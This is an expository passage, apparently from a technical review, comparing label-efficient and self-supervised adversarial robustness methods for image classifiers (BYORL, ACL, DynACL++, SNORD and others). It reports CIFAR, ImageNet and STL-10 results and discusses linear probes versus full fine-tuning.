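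The target's slow movement is meant to keep the network from collapsing to a constant output. Gowal and colleagues also considered passing a clean copy of $v$ through the online network and rewarding agreement between the clean and attacked predictions, as TRADES does, but found that this made collapse more likely.

#### The label sweep

Gowal and colleagues compared BYORL with UAT-FT on CIFAR-10 with 1% to 100% of the labels, using the same network for both. BYORL trains its encoder on all the images without labels, and uses labels only to train an adversarial linear probe on top of it. With 100% of the labels, UAT-FT is PGD adversarial training. The researchers tested both methods with a strong combination of AutoPGD, MultiTargeted and Square Attack.

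Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT with the fewest labels and a few points less accurate with many labels. Across the experiments, BYORL with 500 labels did at least as well as UAT-FT with 5,000 to 10,000. BYORL reached its best accuracy with about 5% of the labels, and more labels did not improve it. This is probably because the labels train only one linear layer in BYORL, while in UAT-FT they affect the whole network.

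BYORL did better against $\ell_2$ attacks of size up to 128/255, or about 0.5. With 500 labels it reached 65.43% robust accuracy, compared with 69.24% for a supervised network that another group had trained on every label. Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised BYORL's robust accuracy to 75.50%, above the best published supervised result at the time, 72.91%. However, Carmon and colleagues had selected these pictures with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels, so the result also depends on more than 500 labels.

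#### ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test because it has a thousand classes and, with 1% of the labels, only about 13 labelled pictures per class. Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL on ImageNet using a ResNet-50 four times the usual width. The scores below are for adversarial linear probes, with robust accuracy measured under AutoPGD at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

| Share of labels | Clean | Robust, AutoPGD |
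|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.14% | 45.44% |
| 10% | 62.39% | 41.58% |
| 1% | 47.07% | 31.57% |

Removing 90% of the labels lowers robust accuracy by about four points, and removing 99% lowers it by about 14. The result with 1% of the labels is still impressive, because an ordinary supervised network with the same share of labels classified only 25.4% of clean images correctly.

BYORL is harder to compare with supervised adversarial training on ImageNet, because the supervised scores come from other networks and other attacks. Gowal and colleagues cite 39.7% for PGD adversarial training and 47.00% for the best supervised method then known. The 39.7% was measured with single-start PGD, a weaker attack than the one they used on BYORL, but BYORL had the advantage of a very wide network. They list no ImageNet result for pseudo-labelling, which was the main comparison in the label sweep.

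### ACL and DynACL++ at 1% and 10% of labels

BYORL and UAT-FT are separate ways to use unlabelled pictures, but it is possible to combine robust pretraining with pseudo-labels. Jiang and colleagues do this with ACL:

1. Pretrain an encoder with ACL on all the pictures, without labels.
2. Starting from those weights, train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures and use it to pseudo-label the rest.
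3. Starting again from the ACL weights, run adversarial training on all the pictures, with a loss similar to that of UAT++.

Without step 1, this procedure is roughly UAT++. The pseudo-labels are "soft", so they give a probability for each class instead of a single class. Since step 3 trains the whole network, the scores aren't comparable with those from linear probes.

Luo and colleagues applied the same routine to DynACL++. The table combines their results with those of Jiang and colleagues, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Selfie is an older pretraining method in which the network learns to choose the right patch for a hidden part of an image.

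| Method | Scores from | Labels | Clean | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | Jiang and colleagues | 1% | 41.88% | 30.46% | – |
| UAT++ | Jiang and colleagues | 10% | 70.79% | 50.43% | – |
| Selfie | Jiang and colleagues | 1% | 53.54% | 37.75% | – |
| Selfie | Jiang and colleagues | 10% | 72.16% | 50.37% | – |
| ACL | Jiang and colleagues | 1% | 75.66% | 50.67% | – |
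| ACL | Jiang and colleagues | 10% | 76.66% | 51.09% | – |
| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 1% | 74.76% | 50.46% | 45.65% |
| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 10% | 75.14% | 50.01% | 45.47% |
| DynACL++ | Luo and colleagues | 1% | 76.77% | 51.30% | 46.95% |
| DynACL++ | Luo and colleagues | 10% | 78.34% | 53.00% | 48.56% |

With 10% of the labels, pretraining makes little difference to robustness. ACL is less than a point ahead of UAT++ under PGD, although its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. With 1%, UAT++ loses 20 points of robust accuracy, while ACL and DynACL++ lose less than two. In Luo and colleagues' runs, ACL even did slightly better with 1% than with 10%, so differences of half a point are probably noise.

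### Pseudo-label accuracy as the explanation

The routine uses ACL's weights both to make the pseudo-labels and as the starting point for adversarial training, and the benefit could come from either use. Robust pretraining may give the network robustness that UAT++ can't learn from so few labels, or it may produce better pseudo-labels.

Jiang and colleagues found that, with 1% of the labels, ACL's classifier labelled 86.73% of the training pictures correctly, compared with 46.75% for Selfie and 37.67% for UAT++. UAT++ was therefore training on mostly wrong pseudo-labels. This fits what Zhang, Han and colleagues argued in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019), that pseudo-label quality is the limiting factor, especially when unlabelled pictures far outnumber labelled ones.

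The errors in the table above support this explanation. With 10% of the labels, UAT++ misclassifies 29% of test pictures before any attack, and PGD changes another 20% from right to wrong. With 1%, it misclassifies 58% before the attack, and PGD changes only 11%. The whole drop in robust accuracy comes from misclassifying clean pictures. More smoothness could not have made up the loss, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which is 41.88% with 1% of the labels.

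Uesato and colleagues tested how many wrong pseudo-labels UAT-FT can tolerate. They trained the first classifier on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%, and then ran UAT-FT on other images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, UAT-FT was 6.3 points better than supervised training without the unlabelled images. Random errors did less harm than the classifier's own errors, which tend to put similar images in the same wrong class.

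These results are consistent with those of Jiang and colleagues. ACL's pseudo-label error rate of 13% is within the range where errors hardly matter, and UAT++'s 62% is higher than any rate Uesato and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, pseudo-label quality therefore seems to be a bottleneck only when the error rate is somewhere above a quarter.

The comparison also suggests that the UAT++ baseline was weaker than necessary. With 500 labels, the first classifier of Uesato and colleagues was right 52% of the time, while the one Jiang and colleagues trained for UAT++ was right only 38% of the time with about as many labels. Jiang and colleagues say they tuned every method as well as they could, but a better ordinary classifier would have closed some of the gap without any robust pretraining.

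### Better pseudo-labels without robust pretraining

If pseudo-label accuracy is what matters, a good pseudo-labeller followed by TRADES should do about as well as ACL or DynACL++. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) ran a very similar experiment in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*. Their pseudo-labeller is FixMatch, a semi-supervised method for ordinary training. It learns from the labelled images as usual, and also predicts a label for a weakly augmented view of each unlabelled image. If its confidence is high enough (here, at least 95%), it uses that prediction as the label for a strongly augmented view of the same image.

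The full method, SNORD, makes two changes to how the robust network learns from these pseudo-labels. First, it draws a class at random according to the pseudo-labeller's probabilities, counts that class as 100%, and averages it with those probabilities. If the pseudo-labeller gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, and the draw gives "cat", the network trains on 85% cat and 15% dog. Second, it keeps training the pseudo-labeller and refreshes the labels as the robust network learns. The robust network's loss has the same form as the TRADES loss, with a weight of 6 on the penalty.

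The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels. The DynACL++ row is the score from Luo and colleagues.

| Source of pseudo-labels | Robust pretraining | SNORD's two changes | Clean | Robust, PGD-20 | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | none | no | 55.58% | 34.52% | 31.68% |
| FixMatch | none | no | 79.91% | 52.06% | 48.72% |
| FixMatch | none | yes | 80.60% | 53.22% | 49.47% |
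| DynACL++ | DynACL++ | no | 76.77% | 51.30% | 46.95% |
| DynACL++ | DynACL++ | yes | 80.54% | 52.30% | 48.45% |
| FixMatch | DynACL++ | yes | 82.17% | 53.78% | 50.37% |

Replacing the ordinary classifier with FixMatch raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 17 points, to 1.8 points above DynACL++. The network in that row started from random weights, so most of the advantage that ACL and DynACL++ have over UAT++ with 1% of the labels can come from accurate pseudo-labels alone.

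Starting SNORD from DynACL++'s robustly pretrained weights still raises accuracy by 0.9 points under AutoAttack and by 1.6 points on clean data. Wu and colleagues ran each setting once, but two SNORD runs at 5% of the labels differed by only 0.04 points under AutoAttack, so the gain may well be real. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the labels, the combination did no better than SNORD alone, reaching 23.19% compared with 23.42%.

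SNORD took about 32 hours to train, including FixMatch, about the same as DynACL++ with its fine-tuning, so FixMatch's advantage didn't come from using less computation. Lower-precision arithmetic also shortened SNORD's training time, and Wu and colleagues didn't use it for the other methods.

FixMatch is semi-supervised, however, and uses the labels throughout its training. A stricter test would pretrain an ordinary SimCLR or BYOL encoder without labels or attacks, fit a classifier on 500 labels, pseudo-label the remaining pictures, and run TRADES from random weights. None of the studies described here did this. There is some reason to expect it to work, since pseudo-labelling doesn't require robustness and ordinary encoders generally classify clean pictures better than robust encoders do. In tests by Gowal and colleagues with every CIFAR-10 label, a standard linear probe reached 94.76%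 clean accuracy on an ordinary BYOL encoder, which had no robustness, and 86.57% on a BYORL encoder trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

#### A second test with FixMatch

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) used FixMatch as a teacher for a robust network. Their method, SRST-AWR, trains on the teacher's soft pseudo-labels and adds a TRADES-style penalty whose size varies by image. The penalty is larger where the network's prediction on the clean image matches the teacher's, and where the attack moves the network's prediction away from the teacher's.

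Varying the teacher and the loss separately shows how much each contributes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a WideResNet-28-5, averaged over three runs.

| Teacher | Robust self-training | UAT++ | Loss of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, labelled pictures only | 46.69% | 46.53% | 49.34% |
| FixMatch | 49.32% | 48.46% | 51.72% |

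The better teacher adds about two to two and a half points regardless of the loss. This is much less than the 17 points in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, as expected, because an ordinary classifier is already fairly accurate with nine times as many labels. The new loss adds about as much as the better teacher.

With both changes, training with 4,000 labels gives 51.72% robust accuracy, the same as TRADES with all 50,000 on the same network, and slightly higher clean accuracy, 84.56% against 83.90%. However, TRADES doesn't use the new loss. When Yang and colleagues trained with their weighted penalty on every label, they got 51.97% robust and 87.01% clean accuracy. By that comparison, removing 92% of the labels lowers robust accuracy by only 0.25 points and clean accuracy by about 2.5 points.

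These scores may be slightly too high because Yang and colleagues may have used the test set to choose among saved versions of the network. They write in one place that they chose by robust accuracy on the test set, and in another that they used a validation set.

The SRST-AWR results with 500 labels give less support to the idea that good pseudo-labels are enough. The method still reached 50.76% under AutoAttack, but only 43.93% with a uniform penalty, as in TRADES. Wu and colleagues got 48.72% from FixMatch and a uniform penalty, with a smaller network and slightly fewer labels. The two training losses differ in other ways, and the strength of the penalty may differ too, so the cause of the gap isn't clear. The results do show that a good pseudo-labeller doesn't guarantee a good result with every robust loss.

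### Smaller budgets and harder datasets

Wu and colleagues also tested budgets below 1%. They held out a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images for validation, so 0.1% of the labels is 45, or four or five per class. The scores are for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. For ACL and DynACL++, they reported the better of the published score and their own.

| Labels | UAT++ | ACL | DynACL++ | SNORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
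| 0.1% | 11.25% | 31.04% | 44.27% | 47.12% |
| 0.2% | 17.93% | 41.89% | 44.46% | 49.74% |
| 0.5% | 22.29% | 45.26% | 45.49% | 49.48% |
| 1% | 27.16% | 46.18% | 46.95% | 49.47% |
| 5% | 42.69% | 47.11% | 48.01% | 49.29% |
| 10% | 46.11% | 47.14% | 48.56% | 49.14% |

With 0.1% of the labels, UAT++ is close to random guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes. DynACL++ loses only about four points between 10% and 0.1% of the labels, so the features it learns without labels must already separate the classes well. SNORD is still ahead at every label budget, and its score hardly changes from 0.2% upwards. With 90 labels, it scores about two points above the 47.60% that Addepalli and colleagues measured for TRADES with every label on the same type of network, although they tested TRADES with a linear probe.

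Having few labels hurts more on CIFAR-100. With 1% of the labels, which is also four or five per class, SNORD reaches 19.00% and DynACL++ 18.43%. Wu and colleagues attribute SNORD's small lead to the many wrong pseudo-labels that FixMatch produces with so few labels. With 2%, SNORD rises to 22.46% while DynACL++ barely changes, at 18.48%, but with 10% both reach about 24%. Yang and colleagues report a steeper fall with a larger network, from 25.58% with 4,000 labels to 16.77% with 2,000.

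On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and somewhat larger images, SNORD reaches 16.70% with 20% of the labels, compared with 17.35% for TRADES with all of them. UAT++ reaches 9.88%. Wu and colleagues didn't run ACL or DynACL++ on this dataset, so it is unknown whether robust pretraining helps more as the number of classes grows.

Label-free training had its largest lead over supervised training on STL-10, where DynACL++ reached 47.21% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues report 69.99% for SRST-AWR with 1,000 labels, and 40.08% for UAT++. The networks differ, and the two groups may have prepared the images differently, so the 23-point gap between SRST-AWR and DynACL++ can't be attributed to the training method alone. But the result suggests that semi-supervised methods can use STL-10's unlabelled images at least as well as label-free methods do.

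The smallest label budgets don't count the labels that researchers use to choose a model. Wu and colleagues choose the saved version of each network with the highest robust accuracy on 5,000 labelled validation images, more than a hundred times the 45 labels in the 0.1% setting. Gowal and colleagues use 1,024 validation images for early stopping, twice the 500 labels in their smallest budget, though they say that BYORL's linear probes hardly need early stopping. Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 validation images. Comparisons between methods that use the same validation set are still fair, but someone with only 45 labels would have almost no data for choosing settings and a stopping point, and could expect a lower score.

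## The same encoder under linear probes and full fine-tuning

Most of the scores so far for label-free pretraining come from linear probes, which keep the encoder frozen. Many researchers instead adversarially fine-tune the whole network with labels. This raises the scores, makes the gaps between methods much smaller, and changes their ranking.

### Seven encoders under three tests

Luo and colleagues evaluated the same encoders with both linear probes and adversarial full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, followed by clean accuracy, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

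| Encoder training | Robust, standard probe | Robust, adversarial probe | Robust, full fine-tuning | Clean, standard probe | Clean, adversarial probe | Clean, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, with labels | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% | 84.35% | 83.22% | 80.23% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% | 77.90% | 75.62% | 78.51% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% | 79.32% | 76.57% | 82.11% |
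| AdvCL, pseudo-labels from CIFAR-10 | 37.46% | 37.28% | 48.58% | 73.23% | 73.15% | 82.31% |
| AdvCL, pseudo-labels from ImageNet | 42.57% | 42.54% | 49.97% | 80.85% | 79.41% | 83.27% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% | 77.41% | 72.87% | 81.84% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% | 79.81% | 78.84% | 81.94% |

Full fine-tuning improves robust accuracy over the standard probe by 18.9 points for RoCL, 11.8 for ACL, 5.5 for DynACL and 2.7 for supervised training. The spread among RoCL, ACL and DynACL shrinks from 18.9 points to 5.5, and RoCL accounts for most of the remaining gap. The other five label-free encoders are within two points of each other after full fine-tuning.

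The supervised encoder ranks second of the seven under either linear probe but fifth after full fine-tuning. ACL goes from 8.6 points behind it to half a point ahead. DynACL++ loses its small lead over DynACL, probably because its extra phase of training on pseudo-labels mainly makes the classes easier for a linear layer to separate, which fine-tuning with true labels also does.

The ranking by clean accuracy also changes. The supervised encoder has the highest clean accuracy under both probes but the second lowest after full fine-tuning. The loss may explain part of this. Luo and colleagues fine-tune with ACL's recipe, which uses the TRADES loss, whereas PGD adversarial training uses cross-entropy on attacked images. Switching to TRADES could by itself lower clean accuracy somewhat while improving robustness.

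The choice between the two linear probes matters much less. Both rank the seven encoders in the same order. Training the linear layer on attacked pictures adds more than three points for RoCL and ACL and at most 1.5 for the others. It also lowers DynACL's clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

Fan and colleagues found an even larger levelling effect when they compared AdvCL with older methods. One older method, AP-DPE from *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020), trains an encoder on three label-free tasks at once. On CIFAR-10, it scores 16.07% under AutoAttack with a standard linear probe and 48.13% after full fine-tuning. Switching from the linear probe to full fine-tuning narrows the spread across the four label-free methods in the comparison from 26.5 points to 1.9 on CIFAR-10, and from 15.6 points to 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

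After fine-tuning, all four methods beat Fan and colleagues' supervised network on both datasets. But that network reaches only 46.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.96% for the supervised network in the table above. AdvCL, at 49.77%, is 3.6 points ahead of the weaker baseline and 0.8 points ahead of the stronger one. RoCL, at 47.88%, beats only the weaker baseline.

RoCL's published probe score under AutoAttack is also doubtful. Fan and colleagues give 28.38%, while Addepalli and colleagues give 23.38%. Both papers list the same clean and PGD-20 scores, so one of the AutoAttack figures is probably a copying error.

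### Why fine-tuning brings the scores together

Adversarial full fine-tuning is itself supervised adversarial training, and here it uses all the CIFAR-10 labels. Every weight can change, so the pretrained encoder only provides the starting weights.

By the figures in Luo and colleagues' table, the attack changes between 32% (DynACL) and 52% (RoCL) of all predictions from right to wrong under the standard probe. After full fine-tuning, this share is between 31% and 34% for all seven networks, including the supervised one. Fine-tuning therefore makes the weak encoders nearly as smooth as the others.

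Much of the remaining difference is in clean accuracy. DynACL's 1.6-point lead over supervised training after fine-tuning comes entirely from classifying more clean pictures correctly, since the attack changes 31.3% of predictions for both. Under the standard probe, by contrast, DynACL made more mistakes on clean pictures than the supervised network but lost fewer correct predictions to the attack.

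### Frozen and overwritten encoders

Two control experiments by Addepalli and colleagues show how much each kind of training can change. Both use WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 and the GAMA attack.

In the first, they took an ordinary network with 80.86% clean accuracy, froze its encoder and trained a new linear layer on adversarial images. Clean accuracy was 80.10%, and robust accuracy was 0%. Even an adversarially trained linear layer can't make up for features that an attacker can change almost at will. Gowal and colleagues got almost the same result on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear layer adversarially on an ordinary BYOL encoder, and its robust accuracy was 0.05% against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 128/255.

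For the second control, Addepalli and colleagues went in the opposite direction and fine-tuned all the weights of a TRADES network on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 60.22% to 76.11%, while robust accuracy fell from 26.36% to 0.11%. Full fine-tuning can therefore erase nearly all of an encoder's robustness, and a high score after adversarial fine-tuning doesn't show that the encoder was robust beforehand.

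A robust encoder, on the other hand, may need no further adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues froze BYORL encoders and trained one linear layer on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on attacked ones. The encoders had also learned from 500,000 extra unlabelled images, so their scores are higher than BYORL's usual ones.

| Attack limit | Linear layer trained on | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
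| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | attacked pictures | 84.96% | 52.75% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | clean pictures | 86.57% | 50.94% |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | attacked pictures | 93.01% | 77.61% |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | clean pictures | 93.19% | 77.09% |

Robust accuracy is measured with the same combination of AutoPGD, MultiTargeted and Square Attack as in the label sweep. Training the linear layer on adversarial images raises it by 1.8 points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and half a point against $\ell_2$ attacks. Gowal and colleagues note that theory does not guarantee such a small difference, and it is larger for RoCL and ACL.

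### Two-layer and nearest-neighbour classifiers

A linear probe tests both whether the features separate the classes and whether a linear boundary is enough to do it. A supervised encoder has an advantage on the second because it learned its features together with a linear layer for the same classes. An encoder trained without labels may hold the same information in a form that a linear boundary separates less well.

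Addepalli and colleagues tried two other classifiers on frozen WideResNet-34-10 encoders from DeACL and ProFeAT. One is a small two-layer network trained on clean images. The other is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the ten training images whose features are closest to those of the test image. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under GAMA.

| Encoder | Linear layer | Two layers | Nearest neighbours |
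|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL, CIFAR-10 | 83.60% / 49.62% | 85.66% / 48.74% | 87.00% / 54.58% |
| ProFeAT, CIFAR-10 | 87.44% / 52.24% | 89.37% / 50.00% | 87.38% / 55.77% |
| DeACL, CIFAR-100 | 52.90% / 24.66% | 55.05% / 22.04% | 56.82% / 31.26% |
| ProFeAT, CIFAR-100 | 61.05% / 27.41% | 63.81% / 26.10% | 58.09% / 32.26% |

ProFeAT leads in every column, but its lead in clean accuracy depends on the classifier. On CIFAR-100, the lead is 8.2 points with a linear layer and 1.3 points with nearest neighbours. DeACL's features evidently hold class information that a linear layer can't use, so much of ProFeAT's advantage on clean images comes from how it arranges the features.

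A second layer raises clean accuracy by about two or three points and lowers robust accuracy by one to three. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in robust accuracy to training the extra layer without attacks.

The robust scores for nearest neighbours are the highest in the table, but they overstate the classifier's robustness. Addepalli and colleagues computed the attack against the linear classifier and then tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on the resulting images. They note that such an attack is weaker than one computed against the classifier being tested.

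### Robust pretraining as a starting point

Chen and colleagues (not the SimCLR group) made the first case for adversarial pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning. Their 2020 work predates contrastive methods such as RoCL and ACL and uses three older label-free tasks. One is Selfie, the patch-choosing task from the label-budget experiments. In the rotation task, the model predicts how far a picture has been turned: 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the jigsaw task, it predicts how the pieces of a picture have been shuffled.

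They pretrained on CIFAR-10 with or without attacks, copied the weights into the first three blocks of a ResNet-50, and initialized the remaining block randomly. They then adversarially trained the whole network with labels. The last column shows the number of epochs in this stage up to the checkpoint they kept.

| Pretraining | Task | Clean | Robust, PGD-20 | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.72% | 47.22% | 99 |
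| Ordinary | Selfie | 85.56% | 50.42% | 60 |
| Ordinary | Rotation | 86.66% | 50.95% | 45 |
| Ordinary | Jigsaw | 85.18% | 50.94% | 46 |
| Adversarial | Selfie | 86.02% | 51.05% | 50 |
| Adversarial | Rotation | 85.66% | 50.40% | 46 |
| Adversarial | Jigsaw | 84.50% | 49.61% | 48 |

Self-supervised pretraining clearly helped here, but making it adversarial made little difference. In the headline result, adversarial Selfie pretraining adds 3.83 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy over a random start. But ordinary Selfie pretraining already adds 3.2 points, and for the other two tasks ordinary pretraining does better than adversarial pretraining. On average, ordinary pretraining leads by about 0.4 points, even though it gives no robustness by itself.

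Chen and colleagues also report that adversarial pretraining roughly halves the number of fine-tuning epochs. Ordinary pretraining saves nearly as many, and neither count includes the pretraining itself.

The ranking of the three tasks also depends on how the encoder is tested. When Chen and colleagues froze the adversarially pretrained blocks and trained the rest of the network on adversarial images, rotation scored 45.10%, Selfie 37.65% and jigsaw 32.59%. After full fine-tuning, Selfie was ahead of rotation, and all three were within 1.5 points of each other.

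Separate pretraining may not be necessary. An earlier method adds rotation prediction as a second loss during supervised adversarial training. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, it was 0.74 points more robust under PGD than adversarial rotation pretraining followed by fine-tuning, though about two points less accurate on clean images. Pretraining did better against 12 kinds of attack that neither network was trained on. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) reports a similar result with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial self-supervised pretraining beat a random start, but it brought no further benefit once the self-supervised loss was part of adversarial training.

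These results don't show how much of DynACL's lead after fine-tuning comes from its robustness, because Luo and colleagues' table doesn't include an ordinary SimCLR encoder with adversarial full fine-tuning. If the pattern Chen and colleagues found also held for contrastive learning, such an encoder would do about as well with a fraction of the pretraining compute.

Some evidence suggests that this does not hold in general. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that robust pretraining is necessary when a network moves to a new dataset. Methods that update only a small part of the weights produced little or no robustness when they started from an ordinarily pretrained network, even with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' setting was easier because they pretrained and fine-tuned on the same images and could update every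 weight.

### The dispute over which test to use

Fan and colleagues argue for encoders that stay robust under a standard linear probe. They object to full fine-tuning because it updates every weight, which makes the advantage of robust pretraining less significant. It also loses the main convenience of a pretrained encoder, the ability to adapt it to a new task in minutes.

The AdvCL paper treats the mismatch between pretraining and the later task as the main obstacle. During pretraining the encoder learns to match views of the same picture, while the later task is to sort pictures into classes, so robustness on the first may not carry over to the second. AdvCL's pseudo-labels are meant to bring the two tasks closer together.

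Under PGD-20, this seems to work very well. AdvCL with a clean-trained linear layer reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10, higher than supervised training, ACL and RoCL, even when their linear layers are adversarially trained. Under AutoAttack, AdvCL's score falls to 42.57%, barely above the 42.22% that Fan and colleagues report for their supervised encoder and well below the 46.23% that Luo and colleagues report for theirs. But the argument for the linear probe doesn't depend on AdvCL, and DynACL++ later came much closer to the goal.

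Recent work on large pretrained models strengthens the argument about convenience. Liu and colleagues, in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, consider it infeasible to adversarially fine-tune an entire foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many people adapt to their own tasks. They leave its weights unchanged and train a separate network to clean up its inputs. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, object that users have to repeat adversarial fine-tuning for every task and that it lowers clean accuracy too much. In their example, an existing method raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. These attacks were easier to resist than AutoAttack because the attacker didn't know the task.

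Fine-tuning can be faster, though. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares PGD with a single-step attack in a procedure that trains a linear layer first and then the whole network. PGD took 4.2 times as long but improved robust accuracy by only 0.08 points at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and by 1.22 points at 8/255.

Addepalli and colleagues prefer linear probes for a different reason, namely that the outcome of full fine-tuning depends on training settings as well as on the encoder. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) give an example of this dependence. They adversarially fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained networks in two ways. The first kept the perturbation limit fixed, as usual. The second started with clean images and gradually raised the limit to its full value.

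A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on images paired with captions was one of the six encoders tested on Cars, a dataset of photographs of different car models. At a limit of 4/255, its robust accuracy was the lowest of the six with the usual fixed limit (1.60%) and the highest with the gradual one (74.10%). The encoder that was best with the fixed limit improved from 43.20% to 57.70% with the gradual one but fell to third place. Robustly pretrained encoders may be less sensitive to the choice between a fixed and a gradual limit, because they don't have to acquire all their robustness during fine-tuning.

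Robustness also depends on when fine-tuning stops. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) followed 231 models and found that robustness at first improves along with accuracy, then declines as fine-tuning continues.

Full fine-tuning matters because people who have the labels and computing power will use them. In the largest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), it worked best overall. The study covers 40 pretrained networks, six small datasets and three budgets: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, five epochs of full fine-tuning, or 50 epochs of training only a linear layer. Robustly pretrained networks clearly did best when resources were limited, but ordinary supervised pretraining did best with enough computation. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the advantage of a robust encoder also shrinks as fine-tuning becomes more extensive. However, all five robust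 networks were pretrained with labels, so the study provides no direct evidence on label-free adversarial training.

Hua and colleagues found that, with a robustly pretrained network, a linear probe can be more accurate than full fine-tuning on some datasets if fine-tuning starts from a random linear layer. To fix this, they train the linear layer adversarially first and then fine-tune the whole network.

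Much of the disagreement arises because the two tests measure different things. A standard linear probe measures how robust and useful the features are before labels can change them. It is the right test for someone comparing pretraining methods or reusing one frozen encoder for many tasks.

Adversarial full fine-tuning measures whether self-supervised pretraining improves supervised adversarial training. A good score can't show that labels are unnecessary, because the final stage uses all of them. Full fine-tuning also needs a different baseline, which is supervised training with the same total computation, preferably alongside an ordinary pretrained encoder. DynACL gains 1.6 points, but its pretraining takes about ten times as many passes as an entire TRADES run.

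## Experiments on what causes the gap

Under a standard linear probe, ACL was 8.6 points less robust than supervised PGD adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and DeACL was 2.7 points behind TRADES with the larger WideResNet-34-10.

Researchers have attributed these gaps to strong augmentation, a pretraining task that ignores classes, an unsuitable teacher, overfitting and network size. They tested most of these explanations by changing the suspected cause and retraining, though some changes also affected other factors. The evidence for network size is only a correlation.

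Unless the text says otherwise, the scores below come from standard linear probes, and robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### Strong augmentation

Contrastive learning groups pictures of the same class indirectly, without class labels. Strong crops and colour changes can make views of different pictures look alike. For example, close crops of fur from two different cats may look similar. Pulling together the representations of each picture's views then also pulls together those of the two cats. With mild augmentation, views of different pictures overlap too little for this to work.

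The drawback of ACL's augmentation is that the training images no longer resemble the test images. Luo and colleagues measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for how far apart two datasets are. ACL's augmentation put the training images six times as far from the test images as the small shifts and flips of supervised training did.

Strong augmentation can also make classes impossible to separate. If two pictures from different classes differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can make them identical, so no classifier can be right about both. CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are always further apart than this with supervised augmentation, but with ACL's augmentation the smallest distance is close to zero, probably because some pictures contain pure black or white areas, and crops of those areas are identical.

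These measurements show only that strong augmentation and low robustness occur together. To test whether the augmentation causes the low robustness, Luo and colleagues retrained ACL with different augmentation strengths. The best fixed strength, halfway between the mildest and the strongest, raised robust accuracy from 37.62% to 41.79%, still well below the 46.23% from supervised adversarial training. DynACL, which starts with strong augmentation and gradually weakens it, reached 45.04%.

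DynACL's other changes explain little of this gain. It adds a momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and blocks gradients through one side of each comparison. Without these two additions, its robust accuracy is still 44.92%. They mostly improve clean accuracy, from 75.76% to 77.41%. Shifting weight from the clean loss to the attacked loss has a larger effect, since removing this shift from DynACL++ lowers robust accuracy from 46.46% to 44.81%. Most of DynACL's 7.4-point lead over ACL therefore seems to come from weakening the augmentation. The exact schedule isn't critical, since DynACL++ scores between 45.8% and 46.5% whether augmentation strength drops every epoch or every 100 epochs.

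The experiment doesn't show why weaker augmentation helps, because weaker augmentation both brings the training pictures closer to the test pictures and separates the classes. Luo and colleagues also found that strong augmentation harms supervised adversarial training, but supervised training has the advantage of not needing it, since the labels already group the pictures. *3SAT*, a later label-free method from Fang, He and colleagues (2025), runs its attacks on unaugmented pictures to avoid the problem.

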